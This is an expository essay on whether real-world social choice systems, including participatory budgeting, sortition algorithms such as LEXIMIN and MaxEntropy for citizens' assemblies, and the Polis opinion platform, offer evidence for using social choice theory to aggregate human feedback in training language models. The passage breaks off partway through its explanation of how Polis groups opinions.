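# Deployed social choice systems as evidence for AI alignment

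## The argument from deployed systems and the terms it uses

Social choice theory studies aggregation rules, which are procedures that turn many people's preferences or votes into one collective decision. In this field, a vote is any statement of preference a person submits, such as a cross beside one name, a ranking of all the options, or a list of acceptable options. Elections are the most familiar example of such procedures, but public bodies run others. Some cities let residents vote on part of the budget, and organisers of citizens' assemblies draw the members by lottery. Taiwan has consulted its public through an online voting tool called Polis, and matching systems assign pupils to schools and donated kidneys to patients.

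In recent years some researchers have also proposed applying social choice theory to the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies train these models partly on people's judgements of what a good answer looks like. People disagree about that, so whoever trains a model has to combine conflicting judgements somehow. This section considers whether the voting and lottery systems already in public use show that the theory can guide this work. It first defines the terms, then covers who makes the claim and on what evidence.

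### Votes and the rules that combine them

The voting rule can matter as much as the votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options.

| Ranking, best to worst | Number of voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

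The Borda rule scores each option by how many other options each voter ranks below it. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. C has six first places and thirteen second places, which makes 25 points; B gets 24 and A gets 20. So C wins, although it has fewer first places than A or B. If each voter had named only a favourite, B would have won with nine votes. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, transfers each of its ballots to that voter's next choice, and elects A by 12 votes to 11.

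On the same ballots, majorities also prefer A to B by 12 votes to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8, so majority preferences form a cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking that respects unanimous preferences and orders any two options solely by how people rank those two. To avoid a dictatorship, designers therefore usually let the group's choice between A and B depend partly on where people rank C.

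Proportionality matters when a vote selects several things rather than one winner. Suppose 60 per cent of a town's voters back only road repairs and 40 per cent back only cycle lanes. The usual rule, which funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, may spend everything on roads. A proportional rule gives each group of like-minded voters a share of the result that matches its size. Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Social Choice*, mention a real case in which a well-coordinated group of citizens captured a large part of a city's budget under the usual rule.

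### How people's judgements reach a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that can already produce text. The developers collect several answers to the same prompt and show them, usually in pairs, to annotators, who pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these picks by giving every answer a score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer y to answer y′ depends only on the gap between their scores: P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Here r is the score and σ is an S-shaped curve that gives one half when the gap is zero and approaches one as it widens. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.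 Each answer has a single score for all annotators, so if 70 in 100 like a blunt answer and 30 like a gentle one, the method treats the split as noise around one shared opinion. Under idealised conditions, the scores rank the answers as the Borda rule would.

A constitution is a written list of principles that a language model learns to use in judging and revising its own outputs. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in 2022. The model writes an answer and rewrites it several times, each time to fit a principle from the list, and the last version becomes a training example. Next, a model uses some of the principles to choose between two answers, and its choices replace those of annotators in training the reward model. This shifts disagreement from the answers to the list of principles, which someone still has to choose. The Anthropic team admitted that it had chosen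 its principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

### What Conitzer and colleagues argue

The 2024 position paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. Conitzer and eleven co-authors hold that three decisions in this kind of training are social choice problems: which people give feedback, what form the feedback takes, and how developers combine it. Developers make these decisions whether or not they notice. Conitzer and colleagues expect that making them deliberately would produce fairer systems that more people accept. They also expect better feedback on factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

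One worry is that feedback from a more varied group will be inconsistent and make the model erratic. The proponents concede that this can happen. Suppose a model should give an answer if and only if it is both safe and helpful. One evaluator finds an answer safe but unhelpful, another finds it helpful but unsafe, and a third finds it both safe and helpful. Majorities then hold that the answer is safe, that it is helpful, and that the model should withhold it. The proponents reply that social choice theory exists to handle such cases, for instance by searching among the consistent sets of judgments for the one closest to what people reported. This is a fair reply, since the theory can describe the problem and offer repairs, but someone must still choose among the repairs.

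The paper is most persuasive where a known defect of voting rules is especially relevant to chatbots. Suppose 52 per cent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but the Chinese restaurant has two floors and each is listed as a separate option. If its supporters split evenly between the floors and only first choices count, the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent. The two floors are clones, options so alike that every voter ranks them next to each other. Clones are rare among restaurants but common among a language model's answers to one prompt, and they can change the winner under several voting rules, including the Borda rule.

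The paper sketches several proposals without testing them in experiments. The most modest replaces the single annotator with a jury. Several people rank the candidate answers to a prompt, an explicit rule merges their rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In a more ambitious design, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. They then simulate the ratings of a large sample that mirrors the affected population and combine those ratings by a rule that anyone can inspect. The simulated voters might instead elect one answer for the language model to imitate, or hold a new vote each time a user sends a prompt, which requires no further training.

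Conitzer and colleagues draw on deployed systems at one point. Where developers cannot question everyone a model will affect, they suggest borrowing the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, so that a small group of evaluators can represent the population. They do not examine how the assemblies turned out, who declined to serve, or whether the public accepted the results. Their argument is conceptual, so a bad experience with any one assembly would not refute it, and good experiences give it little support. They also warn against borrowing methods wholesale. For example, protection against people voting under several names matters on the internet but is pointless at a meeting where colleagues raise their hands.

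### Who argues from the record

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister and now its cyber ambassador, makes the stronger claim. Tang wrote in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025) that Taiwan has "built and tested a model system for broader democratic AI alignment". Tang's main example is Taiwan's response to fraudulent advertisements made with AI. In 2024 the government sent 200,000 text messages to randomly chosen people. A group of 447, matched to the population by age, education, region and occupation, deliberated in tables of ten. Parliament backed new laws unanimously within months, and Tang says the advertisements had gone by 2025.

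Tang helped to build these systems, and the essay does not compare the outcomes with what would have happened without them. A larger difficulty is that Tang uses "alignment" for any arrangement that keeps AI in line with what a society wants, including a law on advertising, whereas Conitzer and colleagues are concerned with how a model should learn from people who disagree. The 447 citizens settled a question of law, and no model learned from them. The essay comes closest to connecting the two when it describes a training method that would reward a model for answers that people with opposing views find reasonable, but Tang reports no results for this method.

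Baumeister and colleagues, ten researchers in computational social choice, give as success stories a proportional rule for city budgets, software that selects citizens' assemblies by lottery, and the voting system of Polkadot, a blockchain. They present these deployments as models of good applied work and do not claim that they prove anything about RLHF. RLHF appears in the same paper as a contrasting case, in which engineers ended up with the Borda rule and its weakness to clones. Baumeister and colleagues write that studies that develop and deploy a rule for a real setting "remain the exception rather than the norm". *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) similarly describes research in the field as "rather theoretical" and in need of applications. Baumeister and colleagues also leave school choice and kidney exchange outside their definition of the field, because the applied work there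 grew up largely in separate communities, so counting those systems as successes of social choice requires a wider definition.

### Four grades of evidence

Support for a rule can come from a theorem, a recount of recorded votes under that rule, a pilot or laboratory study, or a use in which its result was binding.

A theorem establishes what a rule will do for every set of votes that meets its assumptions. Arrow's theorem is one example, and the survey by Halpern and colleagues bases its argument about language models mainly on other theorems. These theorems don't establish whether real annotators and models meet the assumptions.

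In a rerun, researchers take choices that people have already made and apply a different rule to them. The *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) includes a 2018 example, in which Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues tested a voting system for ethical decisions on data from some 1.3 million people. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. No car acted on these choices. A rerun also cannot show whether people would have voted differently if they had known that another rule would count their votes.

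A pilot or laboratory study collects new input from participants. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 American adults propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the outcome and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own list. Such a study can show that it is possible to carry out the whole procedure. It is weaker evidence of how people behave when they have something to win, because the result binds nobody.

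In the strict sense, a rule is deployed when it decides something real. A lottery program that draws a citizens' assembly qualifies because the people it picks receive the seats, even if the government later ignores their advice. The small Polish city of Wieliczka first tried the proportional Method of Equal Shares in a budget vote limited to ecological projects, and Baumeister and colleagues report that other cities became more open to the method afterwards. A binding use is good evidence that officials can operate a rule and that residents will tolerate it, but weaker evidence that the rule did better than the one it replaced, because a city holds each vote only once. To compare the two, researchers usually have to rerun the original ballots under the other rule.

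### The stages that civic systems and model training share

A city budget vote and the training of a chatbot go through similar stages. Someone chooses who gives input and what to ask them, a rule combines the answers, and someone acts on the result.

| Stage | Participatory budgeting | RLHF | Constitution by public vote (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives input | Residents who choose to vote | Annotators whom the developer recruits | A sample of US adults |
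| What they answer | Which projects should the city fund? | Which of these answers is better? | Do you agree with this principle? |
| How a rule combines the answers | Most votes first, or a proportional rule | The fitting of the reward model | A score for agreement across opinion groups |
| What happens with the result | The city pays for the winning projects | The reward model steers further training | The principles steer further training |

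*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) uses one mathematical framework for juries, legislatures and the training of language models. In each, a sample of people's judgements on a sample of questions represents a whole population. The more results a procedure could return, the larger the sample must be. A jury chooses between two verdicts, but a language model can behave in enormously many ways, so a sample large enough for a jury trial could be far too small for training a model.

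The people who run the second stage have a good deal of power that is easy to overlook. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) describes what happens before a budget vote: residents submit ideas, experts estimate the costs, and a consolidation phase removes infeasible or redundant projects. Developers have similar control when they select the answers that annotators will compare. They have little choice but to narrow the options, because the full set in training is every possible setting of the model's parameters, which nobody could rank. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want public input much earlier, on whether to build a system at all, which data to collect and what goals to set. Their paper is a conceptual map and includes no empirical studies of people taking part.

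Members of citizens' assemblies also hear experts and argue with one another before they recommend anything, a step that the standard RLHF procedure lacks. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) reviews research finding that people's preferences change as they do this. An assembly therefore combines opinions that discussion has already changed, while RLHF combines the opinions annotators have when they first see the two answers.

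Budget votes and reward modeling differ most in their final stage. A budget vote ends in a list of projects that any resident can check. A reward model has to score answers to prompts that its raters never saw, on behalf of people who were never consulted, and the language model is then trained further against those scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model can have every property one would want of a voting rule and still produce a language model that lacks those properties.

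## Selecting members of citizens' assemblies by lottery

A citizens' assembly brings together tens or hundreds of ordinary people for several days. Choosing its members by lottery is called sortition. Conitzer and colleagues' proposal for choosing a language model's evaluators would copy sortition more directly than any other civic practice in this field.

### From thousands of letters to one panel

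Organisers cannot compel people to serve the way a court compels jurors, so they recruit in two stages. They first write to thousands of people chosen at random, and those willing to take part form a pool. A selection algorithm then draws a panel of fixed size from the pool. Participedia, an online database of public participation, gives the counts for two Canadian assemblies. British Columbia's government sent 23,034 letters, 1,715 people volunteered, and 158 received seats. In Ontario, 123,489 letters produced 7,033 volunteers for 103 seats.

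People who volunteer for an assembly differ from those who ignore the invitation, and a simple lottery among volunteers would pass that difference on to the panel. Organisers therefore set quotas, which are lower and upper limits on the number of members with a given trait. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, give the example of a 100-seat assembly on climate change in a country where 18 per cent of people are "not very concerned" about it. The organisers might require between 16 and 20 such members. If only 5 per cent of the volunteers hold that view, a simple lottery would seat about five of them. Real assemblies usually have quotas on several traits at once, such as gender, age, education and region.

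### Why volunteers cannot all have the same chance

Suppose a town wants an assembly of ten. Half its adults have degrees, so the organisers require five graduates and five non-graduates. A hundred people volunteer, 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates. Sharing each group's seats equally among its volunteers gives each graduate a chance of 5/80, or 6.25 per cent, and each non-graduate a chance of 5/20, or 25 per cent. Giving every volunteer the same 10 per cent chance would fill eight of the ten seats with graduates on average. No algorithm can meet the quotas and give these volunteers equal chances, because the chances within a group always add up to the number of seats the group receives on average.

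Looser quotas allow somewhat more equal chances of selection. If the organisers accept anything from four to six non-graduates, a panel that always has four gives each graduate a 7.5 per cent chance and each non-graduate a 20 per cent chance. A panel that always has six gives them 5 and 30 per cent. The chances are therefore most equal when the panel has as few non-graduates as the quota allows.

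This calculation is easy with one trait but very difficult with six or seven, because a young non-graduate from a rural district, for example, counts towards three quotas at once. Even finding a single panel that meets every quota is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### How LEXIMIN sets the chances

Older algorithms filled the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a broken quota later. They usually found a panel that met all the quotas, but they didn't control each volunteer's chance of being selected. The algorithm in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) first works out the fairest possible chances and then draws a panel.

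It does this by giving each valid panel P a probability λ(P). The chance of volunteer i is the sum of the probabilities of all panels that include i:

π(i) = Σ λ(P), summed over the panels P that contain i.

LEXIMIN, the version built for practical use, first makes the smallest of these chances as large as possible. The linear programme for this step maximises t subject to π(i) ≥ t for every volunteer i, λ(P) ≥ 0 for every panel P, and the λ(P) summing to one. It usually has many solutions, because the volunteer who is hardest to place determines t and the other volunteers' chances can vary above it. LEXIMIN therefore keeps the lowest chance at its best value, raises the next lowest as far as possible, and continues up the list.

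The number of possible groups of 100 in a pool of 1,000 people has 140 digits, and a linear programme with that many variables would be too large to solve. But fairness in this sense depends only on each person's chance of selection, and Flanigan and colleagues show that some optimal solution always uses just a few panels. The algorithm starts with a short list of valid panels and finds the fairest probabilities over that list. It then uses integer programming, a standard method for optimising over whole-number choices, to find the valid panel whose addition would improve the result most. It repeats these steps until no further panel would help, at which point the solution is provably optimal. Finally, it draws a panel at random according to these probabilities.

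### LEXIMIN against the earlier heuristic

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the heuristic that the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser of assemblies, had used before. They took the pools and quotas of ten real assemblies, run by six organisations in Europe and North America, and drew 10,000 panels from each pool with LEGACY to estimate everyone's chances. LEXIMIN's chances need no estimating, since the algorithm computes them exactly. Six of the ten pools show the range:

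| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance under LEGACY | Lowest chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest pool) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Of By For | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
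| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten pools, LEGACY left at least one volunteer with almost no chance of being selected. The exception was the MASS LBP pool, where the quotas ruled out few panels. The lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26 and 65 per cent of the average chance. In the median pool, 46 per cent of volunteers had a smaller chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

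LEXIMIN maximises the lowest chance of selection, so it was bound to do best on that measure. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when all chances are equal, is a better check because LEXIMIN is not designed to minimise it. LEXIMIN lowered the Gini coefficient by 5 to 16 percentage points, with a median of 12, excluding the MASS LBP pool, where little changed.

The people LEGACY almost never selected had several traits that were over-represented in the pool. Flanigan and colleagues estimate that these people would have to volunteer about 100 times as often as the average citizen for their overall chance of selection to even out, which is impossible when 2 to 5 per cent of people who receive a letter respond.

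This comparison is a rerun on recorded data. A rerun is more trustworthy here than with votes, because the volunteers had signed up before any algorithm ran and few would have behaved differently under a different algorithm. But the comparison is not an independent test, because one of its five authors, Brett Hennig, came from the Sortition Foundation. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), a later and larger comparison, shares an author with the first. Across the 47 pools that all the algorithms in the later comparison could handle, the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer averaged 8.0 per cent under LEXIMIN and 2.1 per cent under LEGACY.

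### Who used it

By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation alone had selected more than 40 panels with LEXIMIN. Flanigan and colleagues also list Cascadia and Of By For in the United States, the Danish Board of Technology, Nexus in Germany and Particitiz in Belgium as users of the algorithm. Several of the researchers and Gili Rusak of Stanford built Panelot, a website that offers the algorithm for free, according to *Can AI make democracy fairer* (2021), an article from Harvard's engineering school. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook for organisers, includes Panelot in its list of tools.

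The organisers asked the researchers not to identify the topics, dates or places of the ten pools in the comparison. One named case is the Citizens' Panel on COVID-19, which Of By For convened in Michigan in autumn 2020. *CMU Computer Scientists Use Algorithm To Innovate Roots of Democracy* (Aupperlee, 2021) reports that a version of the algorithm helped choose the panel's 30 members, who sent 12 recommendations to local, state and national policymakers.

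### Draws that the public can watch

The Michigan panel was also an early case of a public draw. Organisers want public draws because an unexplained choice of members invites suspicion. Between 2017 and 2018, an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections instead of the official procedure, and activists who opposed the assembly's recommendations used this to question whether the assembly was biased.

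For Michigan, the researchers turned LEXIMIN's probabilities into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, in which a panel may appear more than once. A panel with a probability of 2.4 per cent would fill 24 places on the list. Lottery machines then drew three digits to select the panel. A volunteer who appeared on 63 of the 1,000 panels could see that their chance was 6.3 per cent without knowing any probability theory, and could look up other people's chances too. In this case the conversion barely reduced fairness.

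Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, describes a similar procedure for its own assemblies. An algorithm compiles many possible panels that match the required social mix as closely as possible, and a public draw picks one. This similarity does not prove that the algorithm was LEXIMIN. *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* (2023) reports that, for the parliament's first assembly, on food policy, the organisers drew 82 municipalities and then invited 19,327 of their inhabitants. The Bundestag's president, Bärbel Bas, drew the panel on 21 July 2023. The Bundestag's official report on the lottery, *Bürgerrat Ernährung* (2023), documents departures from the plan, such as drawing replacements for municipalities whose registration offices sent their data late.

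A public draw proves that the final choice among the listed panels was random. Spectators still have to trust the software that made the list and the quotas it used.

### Goldilocks: chances neither too low nor too high

LEXIMIN raises the lowest selection chances without regard for the highest, so some volunteers are nearly certain of a seat. That looks unfair to others in the pool, and it rewards anyone who guesses which traits are scarce and falsely claims them. The opposite objective, Minimax, makes the highest chance as small as possible, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance.

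Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed an objective called Goldilocks that penalises both extremes. The algorithm looks for the probabilities that minimise

max(π)/avg(π) + γ · avg(π)/min(π),

where the three functions give the highest, average and lowest chance in the pool, and γ sets how much weight low chances receive. In the town with ten seats and five of each group, the highest chance is 2.5 times the average and the average is 1.6 times the lowest, so with γ = 1 the score is 4.1. On real pools, Baharav and Flanigan found that Goldilocks came close to LEXIMIN's result for the lowest chance and to Minimax's result for the highest, and that a conversion into a public lottery cost little or nothing.

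The improvement looks modest in the later test on 47 pools. The lowest chance of selection averaged 7.7 per cent under Goldilocks, compared with 8.0 under LEXIMIN, and the highest averaged 95.8 per cent, compared with 97.5. The quotas are probably the main reason. In the median pool, the volunteer most likely to be selected had a chance that rounds to 100 per cent under every algorithm tested, including one that draws evenly from all valid panels. Someone who appears in practically every valid panel will be nearly certain of a seat whatever the algorithm's objective. De Azevedo and Gölz report that organisers have used a smoothed version of Goldilocks for real assemblies.

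### Maximum-entropy panels

LEXIMIN and Goldilocks both build their solutions from a small number of panels, which makes the computation possible. As a side effect, two volunteers who each have a fair chance of selection may always serve together or never serve together, and this can't be seen from their individual chances. Many different sets of panels also produce the same individual chances, and which set the software finds depends on arbitrary details of the code.

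De Azevedo and Gölz propose choosing the panel as randomly as the quotas permit, an approach called maximum entropy. When quotas are the only constraint, every valid panel is equally likely. An organiser can explain the rule in a sentence: draw the required number of volunteers at random, and redraw until the panel meets every quota. In the town with ten seats and a quota of four to six non-graduates, this would seat four non-graduates about 77 per cent of the time, five about 20 per cent and six about 3 per cent.

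Carrying out the procedure literally would take far too long, so the MaxEntropy algorithm counts valid panels instead. It goes through the volunteers in order and admits each with a probability equal to the share of the remaining valid panels that include that person. When there are too many quotas to count with all of them at once, it counts the panels that meet some of the quotas and draws repeatedly until one meets the rest. It produced a panel within 20 minutes for 78 of 86 real pools. The other eight pools all had at least eight quota categories.

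MaxEntropy scored 0.91 and LEXIMIN 0.82 on a normalised count of the different combinations of traits in a panel. But the lowest chance of selection under MaxEntropy averaged 3.4 per cent, less than half of LEXIMIN's figure. LEGACY also scored 0.91 for variety, so organisers who replaced it with LEXIMIN seem to have given up some variety in exchange for fairer chances. Flanigan and colleagues had found no such loss in 2021, but they had checked only one pool. De Azevedo and Gölz also dropped one quota category at a time, such as age, and measured how often panels would still meet those quotas by luck. For many combinations of pool and category, LEXIMIN's panels never did.

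A variant called FairMaxEntropy aims to keep each person's chance of selection under LEXIMIN and randomise everything else. It nearly matched MaxEntropy on variety, but it could handle only 48 of the 86 pools with LEXIMIN's chances as the target. Plain MaxEntropy is the version being added to Panelot. De Azevedo and Gölz have published the code and describe a planned screen where organisers choose between algorithms, so assemblies have yet to use MaxEntropy.

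Quotas cannot help a group too small to merit a seat on a panel, but a permanent assembly can give such groups seats on some of its successive panels. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent assembly with changing panels since 2019. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, give the example of a population in which one group makes up half, another a quarter, and two more an eighth each. On a panel of four, only one of the two smallest groups can have a seat, but each can have a seat on one of two successive panels. Their algorithms assume that organisers can select anyone in the population, which real organisers cannot do.

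### Alternates for people who drop out

Months may pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members withdraw or fail to appear. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) looked at 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, where young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at higher rates than others. A panel that satisfied every quota when it was drawn can therefore miss several by its first meeting.

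Organisers keep alternates ready. Some select a complete second panel and pay its members to attend the first day, while others add extra seats for groups whose members they expect to drop out. Instead of guessing, Assos and colleagues use past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. Their algorithm simulates many random sets of withdrawals and chooses the alternates who would, on average, best restore the quotas. It can score the result by whether every quota is met again, or by how far each is from being met. The second score is safer given how poor the data are, because small errors in the estimates make the choice of alternates only gradually worse, whereas under the first score they can make it much worse.

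In tests on records of past assemblies, the method restored quotas better than imitations of current practice and needed fewer alternates. It assumes that members drop out independently, which would not hold in a snowstorm or a rail strike. Dropout can be substantial. The Bundestag welcomed 160 participants to the opening of the German food assembly in September 2023, and 113 voted on the recommendations in January 2024, according to an evaluation summary on the Bundestag's website. Some of the other 47 may have missed only the vote.

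### People who never volunteered

All these algorithms distribute chances of selection only among people who answered the invitation letter. Anyone who doesn't reply has no chance of a seat, however fair the draw, so critics can reasonably question the value of equality within the pool.

Suppose the organisers in the town with ten seats had written to 1,000 graduates and 1,000 non-graduates, and 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates had volunteered. Before anyone replied, a graduate had an 8 per cent chance of volunteering and, as a volunteer, a 6.25 per cent chance of selection, giving a 0.5 per cent chance of a seat. A non-graduate also had a 0.5 per cent chance, from a 2 per cent chance of volunteering and a 25 per cent chance of selection. The unequal chances of selection exactly cancel the unequal rates of volunteering. If every volunteer had had the same chance of selection, a graduate's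 chance of a seat would have been 0.8 per cent and a non-graduate's 0.2 per cent.

The objection has more force than it first seems to, because fairness to volunteers can work against equality among everyone invited. With a quota of four to six non-graduates, LEXIMIN always seats four, so an invited graduate has a 0.6 per cent chance of selection and an invited non-graduate 0.4 per cent. In their 2023 brief, Flanigan and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to require that a group's seats match its share of the population on average over all possible draws, while leaving the quotas loose for any single panel. Two earlier papers by some of the same researchers offered models that reconcile equal chances with a representative panel, but in 2021 Flanigan and colleagues judged that both rested on assumptions incompatible with current practice.

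Even if every group has the right number of seats, the volunteers from a group may not be typical of it. The 20 non-graduates who volunteered may differ from the 980 who did not in ways that no quota covers. According to the 2023 brief, organisers who invite people by post will always under-represent those who do not read their mail. The right kind of randomness might correct the balance for a group the quotas do not cover, but only if belonging to that group does not affect volunteering once the quota traits are taken into account, and nobody can check that from the pool. A developer who used the method to choose evaluators would have the same problem, and would need to know who had turned the invitation down.

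### Wide use and the quality of decisions

The adoption of these algorithms is good evidence that organisers can run them and find them worth running, though Baharav and Flanigan note that many organisers still use heuristics like LEGACY. Adoption does not show whether the assemblies reached better decisions. Flanigan and colleagues compared volunteers' chances of selection, not panels' recommendations. To find out whether the algorithm improves recommendations, researchers would have to give the same question to panels selected in different ways.

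The best-known successes do not supply the missing evidence. The Irish assemblies that preceded the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion met before LEXIMIN existed. Sack and Freier (2024) evaluated the German food assembly in *Wissenschaftliche Evaluation Bürgerrat Ernährung* and concluded that random selection and the management of participation had clearly improved social representativeness. They also judged that the assembly had fully achieved its aim, but credited this success to the members' commitment, professional organisation and a good culture of debate.

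Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, study how large a panel must be for its decision to suit the whole population. When a panel divides a budget among projects, the size they calculate grows with the number of projects and the precision required, but not with the size of the population. Their theorems rest on strong assumptions, namely that organisers draw members evenly from the entire population, that nobody refuses, and that the panel makes a decision that is good for its own members.

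## How Polis collects and groups opinions

A citizens' assembly has to stay small because its members talk to one another. Polis, which dates from 2012, replaces discussion with voting so that thousands of people can take part. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups participants who voted alike. Taiwan, Finland and Singapore have adopted it nationally, and Huang and colleagues used it to collect the principles for their chatbot.

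*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), written by the software's designers, explains the method and the reasons for it. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examines how the software has worked in practice. Gelauff found mentions of 293 Polis conversations, obtained usable data for 271, and focused on 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period. These contain almost 6.9 million votes. They are not a random sample, since he could find only conversations whose results were public, and 22 of the 82 whose country he could identify took place in Slovakia. He plans to release the combined dataset with the final version of the paper, so others cannot yet easily rerun his analysis.

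### From the prompt to the votes

In 2018 a local newspaper and the organisation that maintains Polis held a conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, asking residents what should change to make the area a better place to live, work and spend time. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents took part, and that they agreed on points about traffic, development, internet access and public accountability.

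The convener, the body that sets up a conversation, starts by writing the question and some opening statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. The median convener in Gelauff's data wrote 23 opening statements. The question has to be open. The designers warn against leading questions, such as whether to ban all guns, and questions that ask people to rank options.

Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, because the designers wanted to prevent people from dragging a discussion off topic. Participants who think something is missing can submit their own statement of up to 140 characters for others to vote on.

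Under strict moderation, a new statement appears only after the convener accepts it. Without it, the statement appears at once and the convener may remove it later. Gelauff found that 59 of the 115 conversations whose setting he knew used strict moderation. Conveners rejected about 45 per cent of all submitted statements, though the share was lower in a typical conversation. Polis doesn't tell participants whether the convener accepted their statements.

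Polis's designers acknowledge that moderation can introduce bias and that they rely on well-meaning moderators. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes with other statements in the same conversations. The rejected statements drew more passes but not significantly more disagreement, which suggests that conveners mostly removed unclear or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones. But the comparison leaves out statements that conveners rejected before anyone could vote on them.

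Polis also automatically records a statement's author as agreeing with it, though people may submit statements for other reasons, such as to see how others react. Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict their opinions of their own statements, which was possible for 6,980 of 14,105 statements, and predicted disagreement in 18.5 per cent of these cases. These predictions can be wrong, and authors did lean somewhat more towards their own statements than towards the next one they voted on, so the designers' assumption that authors agree with their statements is reasonable on average. The automatic vote can matter when a statement has only three votes, but it hardly matters when there are hundreds.

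### Which statement comes next

Participants can't choose which statement to vote on next. The software draws it at random, with a weight for each statement:

priority = [(1 − p) · (1 + E) · a · (1 + 8 · 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes the statement has received. The smoothed shares of agree and pass votes are a = (A + 1)/(S + 2) and p = (P + 1)/(S + 2), where A and P are the numbers of agree and pass votes. E is larger for statements that separate participants with different opinions. The last factor favors new statements, since it starts at 9, falls to 3 after ten votes and approaches 1.

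The formula has no term for disagreement to match a, so it favours statements that people agree with. A statement with ten agreements in ten votes has a = 11/12, and one with ten disagreements has a = 1/12. Squaring the ratio of 11 makes the first statement 121 times as likely to come up next if E is the same for both. After 30 unanimous votes on each, it is 961 times as likely.

These are the most extreme cases. A statement that splits ten voters evenly has a = 1/2, so one that all ten agree with is only about 3.4 times as likely to appear, and a high E for the divisive statement can make up the difference. Statements with only minority support are less likely to appear. After many votes, one with 30 per cent agreement has less than a fifth of the weight of one with 70 per cent, other things being equal.

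The designers included the term to promote consensus, and call their routing approach "somewhat ad hoc and heuristic". This routing could inflate the agreement that Polis reports. Among statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 81.7 per cent drew more agreement than disagreement. Participants' statements won a majority 84.2 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the convener's opening statements. The routing may have contributed to these figures, but people may also prefer to write things that others will accept.

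A bug that gave every statement the same weight between March 2025 and July 2026 may help to separate the two explanations. Polis had also weighted statements equally until January 2018. Gelauff suggests isolating the effect of the formula by comparing conversations from the months of the bug with others, but he has not done so. Anyone who used Polis in those 16 months collected votes by a different procedure from the one the designers had published.

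### From votes to opinion groups

Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most cells are empty, because most participants see only some of the statements. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. If 80 per cent of voters agreed and 20 per cent disagreed, everyone who never saw the statement gets 0.6. Polis drops participants with fewer than seven votes, unless they answered everything available to them.

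Polis then applies principal component analysis to the table to place each participant on a two-dimensional map. The first axis is the direction in which people's votes differ most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible. In a Taiwanese conversation about Uber, the axes captured 22 and 6.2 per cent of the variation, so the map left out more than 70 per cent.

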